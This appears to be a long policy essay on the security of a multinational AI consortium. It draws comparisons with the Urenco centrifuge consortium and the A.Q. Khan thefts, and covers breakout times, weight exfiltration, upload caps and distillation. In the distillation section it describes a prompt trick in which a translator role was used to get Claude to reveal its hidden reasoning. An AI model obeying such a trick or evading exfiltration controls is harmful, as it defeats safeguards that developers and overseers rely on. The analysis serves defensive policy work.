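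In a second result, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. The model worked with one researcher, who did not specialize in this branch of cryptography, and the whole effort took about 60 hours and $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

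Nobody was using HAWK to protect anything, and its larger keys remain impractical to break, so the finding itself endangered no one. But a government could look for weaknesses in systems that people do use, and could keep them secret. Sixty hours is well under the three months the IAEA's expert group hoped to have for responding to a nuclear breakout.

These times are also falling. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need, had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length would grow almost sixfold in a year, and newer models have since beaten the trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A consortium could therefore cut the time it has to respond to a seizure from weeks to hours by installing a new model,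 without anyone breaking a rule. There was a jump like this between GPT-5.6 Sol, which never got into Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra, which got in within two days.

### Adapting the model or training a new one

A host might first want to change the shared model, for instance to stop it from refusing certain requests or to train it on secret files. The fine-tune on police records would take about 18 minutes on 1,000 chips, or about three hours for a model ten times as large. Preparing the data and testing the result would take longer, perhaps days or weeks, but a host could prepare the data before the seizure.

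Fine-tuning is also hard to prevent because of its small scale. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines chips with built-in rules about their use. Aarne and Petrie expect that breaking rules on large-scale development would require tampering with many chips, while even a few would be enough for fine-tuning.

Training a new model takes much longer, and how much longer depends on the model's size. A cluster of 100,000 chips working at 40% of peak speed would need about seven hours for a run of 10²⁴ operations, the size above which Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about four times as many operations, which the cluster could complete in 28 hours. A host that already had a better model would gain little from repeating DeepSeek-R1,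 but it could use a run of that size to build a specialised model.

Training a new frontier model would take months. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take a month on the same cluster, and a run ten times larger would take about two months on 500,000 H100-equivalents. Those figures cover only the final run. The developers also need data, trial runs, repairs and further training afterwards, and many of the people who know how to do this work would have left with the partners.

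The partners would have some time to respond if a host seized a finished cluster to move ahead alone, but they would have more if the host had to build one first. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, and that the fastest planned gigawatt data centre will take 12.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how response time changes while an agreement lasts. Two rival countries pause development, and the one behind secretly restarts. It begins six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up, because it had relied on learning from the leader's progress, and the leader has stopped. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. If computing power doubles every six months, a secret restart two years into the pause would take only 5.74 months to catch up. In Gan's example, the agreement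 stops being worth its monitoring costs once that time falls below 6.89 months, which happens after about a year and a half.

Gan takes several of the inputs from a hypothetical scenario, so the exact number of months means little. The direction of the result is more reliable. Regular chip deliveries to renew a shared cluster give the supplier leverage over the host, but each delivery also shortens the time the host would need to train a new model. A host would start from a stronger position than the country in Gan's example, because it would already have the latest shared model and would not need to catch up. The partners would have to respond before the host built a lead large enough to matter, and nobody knows how long that would take.

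### What harm needs besides chips

Besides computing power, most misuse requires people willing to do the work, access to whatever the host wants to attack or watch, and often the compliance of thousands of others.

For cyberattacks, the need for people is the weakest of these obstacles. An enrichment breakout needs plant operators, metalworkers and weapon designers, any of whom might refuse or talk, but one researcher was enough for the attack on HAWK. People still slow an attack down when they have to check the model's work. Claude also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic reports that the model found the improvement in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The HAWK attack was quicker to check because anyone could run it and see whether it worked. A network break-in is also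 quick to check, because attackers can see whether they have gained access.

Access is a more serious obstacle. The AI Security Institute says its ranges begin with the attacker already connected to the network. In a real attack, the host would have to gain that initial connection to each target, and defenders might notice and cut it off. An open seizure would also put them on alert. But intelligence services often gain such access long before they use it, and under the IAEA's pessimistic assumptions, a host would already have it.

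To misuse the cluster at home, the host needs other people to comply. A model can search a country's phone records in an afternoon, but arresting the government's critics takes police officers, and holding them takes cooperative courts and prisons. Propaganda needs accounts that people trust and time for opinions to shift. Even if the model designs a physical weapon perfectly, building it takes materials and a workshop. In all these cases, the partners would probably have weeks or months before the worst of the harm, although they could no longer see what the host was doing with the cluster.

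The table compares these estimates with the nuclear one. The last two columns are judgements, and the middle column applies the IAEA's assumption that the host has prepared everything in advance.

| Misuse | Machine time | Breakout time, host prepared | Breakout time, host unprepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making one nuclear weapon, at a plant of Almelo's size | 3 to 9 hours | Weeks | Many months |
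| Cyberattack with the shared model | About 15 hours per network | Hours to days | Weeks |
| Cyberattack with a fine-tuned model | The same, plus minutes or hours of training | Days | Weeks |
| Political repression with the shared model | Hours | Weeks | Months |
| Training a new frontier model | 1 to 2 months | Months | Most of a year or more |

The results being compared differ greatly in scale. A nuclear weapon can destroy a city, while a company might lose only some files in a break-in. If breakout time is measured to the first result as dangerous as a bomb, an AI host might need much longer than a few days, because it would have to break into many important networks and use them together. This is the main reason to think that partners might have longer than the cyber range suggests. However, the host could attack those networks at the same time, and the partners would have no agreed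 quantity, like 25 kg of U-235, for judging when the damage was about to become severe.

A committee that must agree unanimously would almost certainly be too slow to stop a prepared host from running the shared model. Export bans and sanctions would be slower still. The partners would have to agree on their response before any seizure. For example, they could plan to cut the site's outside connections as soon as their staff lost access, or rely on an off-switch that doesn't require a meeting. Those measures would stop the cluster, but they would end the misuse only if the host had not already moved the weights elsewhere.

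## Trained models can be copied; enriched uranium cannot

Anyone who moves weights out of a cluster copies them, and the original stays in place. But if a host takes a kilogram of uranium from a shared plant, the plant has a kilogram less, and nuclear inspectors base their bookkeeping on this.

### Counting uranium

The bookkeeping is called material accountancy, and it works much like a bank statement. The operator records the plant's stock at the start of a period, adds what arrives, subtracts what leaves, and then measures what is actually there. The IAEA calls any gap "material unaccounted for":

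unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 tonnes, receives 50 and ships 40, it should have 110. If inspectors find 109, somebody has to explain the missing tonne.

The gap should be zero for items that inspectors can count, such as sealed cylinders, but it almost never is for gas in pipes, because every measurement is slightly wrong. The IAEA expects a typical error of 0.2% when an enrichment plant balances its uranium accounts. If Urenco's plant at Almelo made 4% reactor fuel all year, its natural uranium feed would contain about 62 tonnes of U-235, and 0.2% of that is roughly 120 kg. The 4% fuel needed to make one bomb contains about 27 kg of U-235. If a host took that much, inspectors using the annual balance alone could not distinguish the loss from ordinary measurement error.

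So a missing kilogram is good evidence in a storeroom but poor evidence in a commercial plant's annual accounts. Inspectors get better evidence by balancing the accounts more often, adding up the discrepancies over several periods, and counting and weighing cylinders. That much fuel would also weigh about a tonne as gas, and the host would have to get it out of the building and finish enriching it somewhere else. The accounts are less precise than people often suppose, but any uranium the host removes is still missing from the plant, and inspectors have more than one chance to notice.

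### Why a copy leaves no gap

If partners kept the same accounts for a model as for uranium, the accounts would show nothing missing after a theft, because the partners would still have the original however many copies the thief made. A skilled intruder can copy the weights without altering the original file, as SecurityWeek points out, so the owner may never find out.

Partners therefore have to record the data that leaves the cluster and search the people who leave it. Shared presence leaves less room for error at a cluster than at an enrichment plant. Staff at the plant who miss a theft may still find that uranium is missing at the next stocktake, but a stocktake at a cluster will not reveal that a model was copied, because the original is still there.

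Partners would also struggle to undo the theft of a model, whereas stolen uranium can be returned or diluted. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran shipped more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. An operator can also dilute weapons-grade uranium with natural uranium. Diluting one bomb's worth to 4% takes about 730 kg of natural uranium, and re-enriching it to weapons grade would take about 1,800 SWU. Almelo could in theory do that in three hours, so dilution is useful mainly once the partners have the plant back.

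If a host hides some enriched uranium and returns the rest, inspectors can use the plant's capacity and the amount of uranium that went in to calculate the most it could have made, then compare that with what came back. No similar calculation limits how many copies of a model's weights a host could have made, so it could wipe a disk in front of its partners and still have a copy elsewhere.

Because trained models can be copied, sanctions put less pressure on a host that breaches the agreement. Sanctions work partly because partners can lift them once a government reverses what it did. But a host that had deleted its copies could not prove it, so its partners would have to trust it or keep the sanctions permanently. If they kept them, the host would have little reason to delete anything.

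At least one leading model, and perhaps two, has already leaked and cannot be recalled, according to RAND (2024), an American research institute. Its examples are a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and a Mistral model that followed in January 2024.

### Thirteen minutes or ten days

The size of the file is the best protection against copying. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A connection that carries ten billion bits a second (10 Gbit/s) would move it in a little over 13 minutes. If the cluster could send out only 100 gigabytes (GB) a day, copying the model would take ten days, even if the thief used the whole allowance.

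| Limit on outgoing data | Model of 1 terabyte | Model of 10 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s, no daily cap | 13 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 100 GB a day | 10 days | 100 days |
| 10 GB a day | 100 days | 2.7 years |

A thief could shorten these times by compressing the weights. At half a byte per weight, for example, the ten days become five.

Ryan Greenblatt made the case for such caps in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Defenders usually have to keep intruders out of every computer, but a cap on the outgoing cable is simple and still works when an intruder controls all the computers behind it. Greenblatt guessed that caps had about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break in physically, and a 60% chance of being a useful line of defence.

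The cap on outgoing data also limits answers to customers, which leave over the same cable. Customers' questions don't count toward the cap because they travel inward, and much of a model's intermediate work can stay inside the cluster. According to Sam Altman, whom Greenblatt cites, OpenAI was generating about 100 billion words a day in early 2024. As plain text, that is about 530 GB a day, five times the cap.

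Greenblatt's solution is to put a weaker model that nobody minds losing on both sides of the boundary. The weaker model predicts each word of the answer, and the cluster sends only enough information to correct the prediction, so predictable words need almost no data. In a small experiment, Redwood Research compressed output to less than one bit per token. At one bit, OpenAI's 2024 output would shrink to about 17 GB a day and fit easily within the limit on outgoing data.

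In a more optimistic example, Greenblatt imagines a future 100-terabyte model writing a short book for every person on Earth. Together, the books take up only a tenth as much space as the model. This assumes 0.1 bits per token, which the experiment suggested would be hard to reach without further measures. At one bit per token, the books would take up as much space as the model. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) goes further and suggests that the most capable models should only answer short questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full text for the user.

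Caps would suit a consortium that mostly produces text for a few ministries, but would work much less well for one that produces video or sends large scientific datasets to universities.

A cap on outbound data also depends on who controls the building. It can stop a foreign hacker, or an engineer who works remotely, from copying the model in an afternoon. But after a seizure, the host can remove the device that enforces the cap or take the disks. Partners could make the stolen disks useless by encrypting the weights or dividing them between countries, but that protection depends on who holds the keys and the missing parts.

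### How well companies guard their weights

RAND's 2024 report, based partly on interviews with 32 experts, defined five security levels by the attackers a system could probably stop. Security level 3 (SL3) should stop criminal gangs or untrustworthy insiders. SL4 should stop most ordinary operations by the leading cyber powers, and SL5 should stop most of their top-priority operations.

In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 controls to protect its weights, including a rule that two people must authorise access and a preliminary limit on outgoing data. It designed them mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside assessment from 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. Companies keep many details of their security private, so this rating is an informed estimate.

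The companies do not promise much more. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, aims for strong protection against most attempts to steal weights but says the company cannot guarantee a specific level of protection against future attackers. In May, Anthropic doubted that fully isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

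Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe what the highest security level might require. Their draft puts the weights in a network with no outside connection and uses hardware to limit what leaves it. Each store of weights must stay in one building, with no network link to any other store, so larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks. They want developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. They admit that their rules may make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites, which would be a problem for a consortium that wanted to spread its cluster over several countries.

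For a consortium, the gap between SL3 and SL4 matters more than when SL5 becomes achievable. SL3 is not built to stop the intelligence service of a capable host. If a consortium protected its weights only as well as today's companies do, such a service could probably copy them without seizing anything. SL5 would make secret theft much harder, but it still depends on guards who want to keep the weights inside the building, and after a seizure the guards would work for the host.

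### Copying a model through its answers

A partner can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. Developers do this legitimately to make cheaper versions of their own models, but they can also do it with a competitor's model.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Сизов's *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (2026), the company had counted almost 200 million exchanges in five campaigns by September. It attributed 151 million of them, made between May and July,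 to Alibaba.

The most valuable answers include the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a weaker model can then learn the method as well as the result. Anthropic normally shows users only a summary of this reasoning. One attacker bypassed this by telling Claude it was an experienced translator and asking it to translate its working memory into Japanese.

The NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six companies, including Moonshot, which they said had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. They also called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The published numbers do not establish that claim because, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes, they do not measure how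 much distillation contributes to China's AI industry. The number of exchanges with a model indicates the scale of an attempt to copy it more than how much was copied.

Caps on outgoing data would hardly slow this down. If an average answer had 1,000 tokens, or about 4 kilobytes of text, the first 16 million answers would total 64 GB, less than the daily cap of 100 GB. The 151 million answers linked to Alibaba would take about six days.

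A copy that an outsider extracts from a model is incomplete. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that the model's refusals may limit how much of its dangerous knowledge the outsider can extract. But Anthropic warns that whatever the outsider does extract is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

A consortium would be more exposed to distillation than a company, because its partners have a right to use the model heavily. A government that sent the model ten million questions about software might be modernising its tax office or training a replacement model. The American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, but a consortium that secretly gave a member worse answers would face a serious dispute when the member found out. Eurodif's customers could use its fuel for thirty years without learning how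 to enrich uranium, whereas a partner in an AI consortium gains better alternatives to membership just by using the model it paid for, and so comes to depend less on the other partners.

### What a thief still needs

According to RAND, a thief needs both chips and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, though the thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

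Running a stolen model on a small scale takes few chips. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a one-terabyte model fits on 16 of them with some room to spare. Renting 16 H100s would cost about $900 a day at the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour each. That is enough for a spy agency with a short list of targets. Replacing the consortium's service for a whole country, or using the model to speed up AI research, would take thousands of times as many chips. Restrictions on chips therefore limit what a thief can do with a copy, but they don't prevent small-scale use.

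Stolen weights also lose value as other models improve. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks are doubling at least every four months. After a year at that pace, competing models would be at least eight times as capable as a stolen one by the same measure, and defenders would have used newer models to fix many of the flaws it could exploit. Enriched uranium will be as useful to a bomb-maker in fifty years as it is today.

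But the ageing of a copied model protects some victims better than others. A model that can sort through a country's phone records this year will still be able to do so next year, and the people in those records have no equivalent of a software patch to protect them.

### After a copy has left

If the host already has a copy of the model and enough chips elsewhere, it has less reason to seize the cluster. It can keep its seat on the committee, continue to receive improved models, and misuse the copy in a government data centre that no partner visits. For hosts with large computing resources of their own, this kind of misuse is probably a greater danger than open seizure.

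Seizure would still give such a host more chips, control over the next model, and any stored records of its partners' requests. The host could also shut its partners out. A host with few chips of its own would gain the most from seizing the building, because without it the host could use its copy of the model only for small jobs.

Each partner could keep a copy of the finished model at home. A host that seized the cluster could not then take the model away from the others, and those with chips could keep using it. Partners in a shared enrichment plant cannot do this with fuel, because dividing a stock leaves each of them with less. Being able to copy the model is a considerable attraction for a partner that mainly fears losing its supply.

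Each additional site that holds a copy of the weights is another place they can leak from. If each site had an independent 2% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 2% with one site, nearly 10% with five, and about 18% with ten. The 2% is only an illustration, and real risks would not be independent, since a flaw in shared software could expose every site at once.

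A consortium can add partners without adding copies, however. Ten countries could keep the weights in one building in the host country and send the other nine only the model's outputs. Having more nationalities in that building might even make theft harder, if two people from different countries had to approve every use of the weights. The risk of theft depends more on how many copies exist and how many people can reach them than on how many countries belong to the consortium. But the partners would again have to choose between independence from the host and fewer ways for the weights to leak.

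Suppliers and contractors also create ways for models and know-how to leak. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had used a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work. One was Claude Mythos Preview, which they had been able to reach for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic closed the gap within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any weights. A consortium would have contractors from several countries, under several governments' rules on background checks, and some of them would have valuable knowledge that limits on outgoing data could not protect. As RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out, the know-how behind a model is not stored in a single file as the weights are. A person can pass some of it on in a brief conversation.

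## What people carry out: A.Q. Khan at Urenco and staff at AI companies

Urenco lost its centrifuge designs mainly through Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who never worked for Urenco itself. In May 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering laboratory and a subcontractor to Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), the Dutch partner in the consortium. Albright bases his account in *Peddling Peril* partly on a secret 1979 Dutch government report.

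### Inside the Dutch centrifuge project

Under the consortium's rules, people from outside the three countries needed the Joint Committee's approval to see confidential information. FDO avoided asking for it by saying that Khan would do metallurgical research and see only papers below the level that needed approval. The Dutch security service, the BVD, found nothing suspicious, and an official cleared him for low-level Dutch information. According to the 1979 report, it was "highly unlikely" that the economics ministry would have approved a full application.

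Khan soon saw far more than his clearance allowed. He was friendly, good at his job and fluent in German, so in 1974 FDO had him help translate a backlog of German centrifuge documents. He spent 16 days on this work, according to Nonproarchive's *Part 1* (2021), which summarises a British government file. He did some of it in the "brain box", a temporary building beside the Almelo plant that held classified designs. By the time he left FDO, he had detailed designs of two Dutch centrifuges and a German one, the G2.

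FDO also let Khan's wife, who had no clearance, translate Dutch reports at home. Some of those reports concerned the 4M, then the most advanced Dutch machine. The Dutch broadcaster VPRO obtained the secret report on the Khan case and quoted it in *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie* (2005). The version that the Dutch government gave parliament in 1980 did not mention the 4M, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, an online archive of Dutch nuclear history.

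Better vetting in 1972 might not have helped, because Khan had probably not yet decided to spy. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and that September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering to help. The Dutch investigators doubted that Pakistan had planted him. Urenco officials suspected that Pakistan had recruited him earlier than he admitted, but on either account he decided to spy after he was hired.

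### The warnings

In mid-1975, Khan asked Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's house. The Dutch Interior Ministry's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021) accepts that Veerman twice telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously that year and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. Officials could not establish whether he named Khan. The 1979 investigators dated his warning to September 1976, nine months after Khan had left, but Veerman told the police in 1980 that he had alerted his superiors while Khan still worked there.

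FDO dismissed Veerman in 1978, officially for lack of work. In 2020 the Dutch whistleblowers' authority found it plausible that his reports had contributed to the dismissal. Veerman said a director had told him it would be better to burn a letter from Khan than to let the police see it.

Suppliers gave clearer warnings. In August 1975 a Pakistani diplomat tried to buy inverters, which control a centrifuge's speed, from Emerson. The company recognised a design made for Urenco and raised the alarm. A French firm then received an order based on a UCN report, and UCN linked it to Khan. At a trade fair in Basel that autumn, UCN staff overheard him asking suppliers suspicious questions, and UCN told the economics ministry.

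Ruud Lubbers, the economics minister, chose to have Khan watched instead of arrested. Lubbers later said that he "did not think about proliferation at that very moment" and had worried about American and Japanese competitors. FDO moved Khan to less sensitive work, which made him more careful, and the BVD found no clear evidence against him. On 15 December 1975 Khan left for Pakistan "on holiday" and did not return. FDO sent him a reference and wished him luck.

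In 2005 Lubbers said that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go, according to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*. But the CIA's 1975 station chief in the Netherlands told Albright that he had not known Khan's name. A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison in November 1983, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because of procedural mistakes. By 2005 the criminal file had disappeared, probably because it was destroyed as a matter of routine.

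### From drawings to a bomb

| Date | Step | Years after 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Khan translates German centrifuge documents | 0 |
| December 1975 | He leaves the Netherlands | 1 |
| April 1978 | Pakistan first enriches uranium, by Khan's account | 4 |
| About 1982 to 1985 | It produces weapons-grade uranium; estimates differ | 8 to 11 |
| 1987 | Khan's network supplies centrifuge technology to Iran | 13 |
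| May 1998 | Pakistan tests nuclear weapons | 24 |

Pakistan could not make most of the parts in the drawings, so it bought them. Khan took home a list of about 100 suppliers, which the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, thinks may have mattered more than the designs. A Dutch firm sold Pakistan more than 6,000 special steel tubes. In late 1976 and early 1977, Pakistani buyers also asked Dutch firms for rotor discs, vacuum valves and a complete centrifuge for laboratory use, according to a declassified US State Department cable. Khan was still writing to Veerman for photographs in 1977. Even with stolen designs and an expert who had worked on the project, Pakistan still needed years of help.

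The Dutch government's 1980 report concluded that Khan had saved Pakistan considerable time. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues from the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help, which is a reason to doubt that the theft was decisive. But Khan wrote that Pakistan would have abandoned the project early if it had tried to make everything at home. Kemp and Khan could both be right, since a patient programme might have succeeded eventually, but Pakistan's leaders wanted a bomb soon.

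Khan then passed the technology to other countries. *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, by Albright and Hinderstein, reports that Iran received 500 of Pakistan's first-generation centrifuges in the mid-1990s, enough to make about a quarter of the weapons-grade uranium needed for a bomb each year. Libya ordered 10,000 of the better second-generation machines and received a weapon design. North Korea probably got designs and a few sample centrifuges. Western governments intercepted a shipment to Libya in October 2003, and Khan confessed in early 2004.

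Centrifuge drawings, unlike uranium, can spread by copying. Khan kept some in a flat in Dubai, and Pakistani investigators concluded that his associates had copied them for Libya, according to Fox News' *The A.Q. Khan Report by Pakistan ISI*.

### What joint ownership contributed

Most of the failures could have happened at a purely Dutch plant. FDO would still have given a helpful employee too much access, let him take classified papers home and ignored a colleague's warnings. Pakistan based its first centrifuge on a Dutch design, which Khan could have stolen without any consortium.

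But joint ownership put German designs within Khan's reach, because the partners shared documents and he helped translate them in the Netherlands. Pakistan's second-generation centrifuge, which Libya later ordered, was a copy of the German design.

Responsibility for security was also divided, because the three governments agreed common rules but each enforced them at home. The energy minister Norman Lamont told the British parliament that the Dutch had not sought clearance for Khan, reported his departure or disclosed the breach until long afterwards (Hansard, *HC Deb 18 December 1979 vol 976 cc554-71*, 1979). Britain asked for a full report only in April 1979, after newspapers had published the story. By that December, it had still received no satisfactory explanation for the Dutch silence.

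The partners did know about the attempt to buy inverters. Nonproarchive's *Pages 185-186 from FCO 96/1077* (2023) shows that Dutch officials noted it at the margins of a joint security meeting in October 1975. None of the three countries proposed further action, because the inverter was unclassified, it had many ordinary uses, and they did not yet regard Pakistan as a proliferation risk. Britain did not control exports of such inverters until November 1978. If the Dutch had also told their partners about Khan, the attempt would have looked much more alarming.

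Joint ownership also created the rule most likely to have stopped Khan. Urenco required the consent of two foreign governments for a Pakistani employee, while a purely national project might have had none to consult. The rule failed because the subcontractor that wanted to hire Khan also estimated how much he would see, and no partner checked the estimate. An AI consortium could avoid this by having a joint office clear everyone with sensitive access, including contractors. It could also let staff report suspicions directly to every partner government, whereas Veerman could turn only to his employer and the Dutch authorities.

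### What Urenco changed afterwards

The first reforms were modest. In September 1979 the Joint Committee concluded that its rules were adequate in principle but that the partners needed to apply them properly. Each country's security authorities would now report regularly on whether the partners were doing so. These changes came too late to keep the technology from Pakistan and may not have been enough, since agents of Iraq also stole Urenco technology, according to Hibbs and Rengifo.

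Since at least the mid-1990s, the governments have shared a data protection system backed by their police and counterintelligence services. In the 2000s Urenco moved its centrifuge know-how into a separate business, the Enrichment Technology Company, which it owns jointly with a French partner. That company designs and builds the centrifuges. The firms that run the enrichment plants in Europe and the United States are not supposed to know what is inside the centrifuges, and a few regulators and installers see limited classified details.

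An employee in Khan's position today should therefore find much less to steal.

### What can leave an AI company

Staff can take weights, code, documents or knowledge from an AI developer. Caps on outgoing data slow the theft of weights but would hardly affect the theft of code and documents, which are much smaller. Guards cannot detect what a researcher remembers, such as which training method worked and which others failed.

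In the main criminal case, Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of those chips work together. The 2024 indictment alleged that he had pasted the material into a notes program and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. While still at Google, he founded a company in China that planned to train large models.

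A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a year in prison minus one day and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Business Today reports a fine of $25,000, but Miller (2026) reports $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

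Companies have also gone to court over staff who joined a rival. Anthony Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files from Google's self-driving car project before leaving in 2016 to start a company that Uber bought. Uber settled with Google's sister company Waymo in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. A court sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison in 2020, but President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it. In 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer for allegedly copying confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. xAI then sued OpenAI, which denied wrongdoing.

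These cases all involve files, which leave records that a court can examine. Most know-how probably moves legally, when people change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and in 2025 Meta hired a group of researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. California, where many of the leading developers are based, does not enforce most noncompete agreements. Former employees are still barred from disclosing trade secrets, but they remember which experiments failed.

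Staff would move even more in a consortium, because partner governments would send researchers for a few years and then want them back. Many countries have acquired nuclear expertise this way. States that build nuclear weapons rarely recruit foreign scientists, but many of their first specialists trained abroad and then came home, according to Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. Unlike Khan, whom Urenco could treat as an outsider who should never have seen the designs, an AI consortium's returning researchers would have been entitled to see the training methods. Their governments would then need the consortium less.

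Keeping out people from non-member countries, as Urenco tried to do, would not solve this. It would also hurt an AI project more than it hurt Urenco, because the leading AI developers recruit worldwide.

### How soon a leak becomes useful

Pakistan first enriched uranium about four years after it obtained the German documents. A leaked training method can be put to use much faster because the recipient has no parts to machine. A trial run of 10²² operations would take about seven hours on 1,000 chips of the kind used in the earlier examples, so a developer could test the method overnight. Adding it to a large model might then take weeks or months.

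DeepSeek's R1 offers a rough check on this. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the training method secret. Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released a comparable model and described its own method. DeepSeek is not known to have had OpenAI's method, so a developer of similar skill that had it might have been faster.

The table gives rough estimates for a recipient that already has a good AI team and enough chips.

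| What leaks | What the recipient still has to do | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip designs | Adapt them and find a factory | Years |
| A training method | Test it and train a model | Weeks to months |
| Weights | Load them and run the model | Hours to days |

One reply is that recipients also need tacit skill, the practical knowledge that people gain on the job and struggle to write down. In AI this includes spotting early that a training run is going wrong, or judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold for a large model. Ding's case fits this reply. His lawyer told the jury that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. But a lack of tacit skill may not explain this, because Ding had taken plans for chips and supercomputers, which even an expert team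 would be slow to use, and Google caught him soon after he left.

Tacit skill protects a developer much better against stolen documents than against departing staff, because the staff take the skill with them. The need for it also slows a beginner more than an established competitor. DeepSeek already had experienced researchers, so it needed only months to match o1. A member of an AI consortium would probably resemble DeepSeek more than Pakistan in 1975, since its own people would have trained the shared model.

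A shortage of chips is harder to overcome. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take nine or ten months on 10,000 chips. If a leaked method halved the computing needed, the recipient could finish in under five months, but a developer with 100,000 chips and the same method would need two weeks. A partner that left with the know-how but few chips would therefore remain well behind. A host that had seized the cluster would not face this limit.

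The other partners could withhold know-how from the host only by keeping its citizens off the teams that design and train the models. They could probably do this for some jobs, since technicians can replace chips and cooling pumps without seeing any training code, much as Urenco's operators run centrifuges they cannot build. But researchers need to read the code to improve it, and a host that supplied the land, the electricity and much of the money would almost certainly want some of its own citizens in those jobs.

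## Published science and commercial secrets

Researchers at CERN take what they learn back to their own countries, as its members hoped. Hoos and Irgens, who sit on the board of a European association of AI laboratories, list this transfer of knowledge among six reasons for CERN's success. CERN can welcome it because it publishes its results, so departing physicists have few secrets to take. An AI consortium that published its results would have far less know-how to guard, but it would give away technology that people can misuse.

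### What members must share

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires the laboratory to publish the results of its own experimental and theoretical work or otherwise make them generally available. Member states must also make it easier for people and scientific information to move between them, but a government may withhold any information that it thinks would harm its security if shared.

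ITER must also publish its scientific results, but only after allowing time to apply for patents and similar protection. Its rules treat what members invent for the project differently from what they bring to it (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006). A member owns what it invents for ITER, but must license it free of charge to the other members for publicly funded fusion research and offer it to them for commercial fusion on terms at least as good as any outsider gets.

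Members can keep more of their existing knowledge to themselves. If the machine depends on a trade secret inside a component, the ITER organisation gets the right to use that secret to run and repair the machine, but must keep it confidential. The other members have a weaker claim, because the owner only has to try to sell them either a licence or the finished component, with the secret still inside it. No member has to break its own export controls for ITER.

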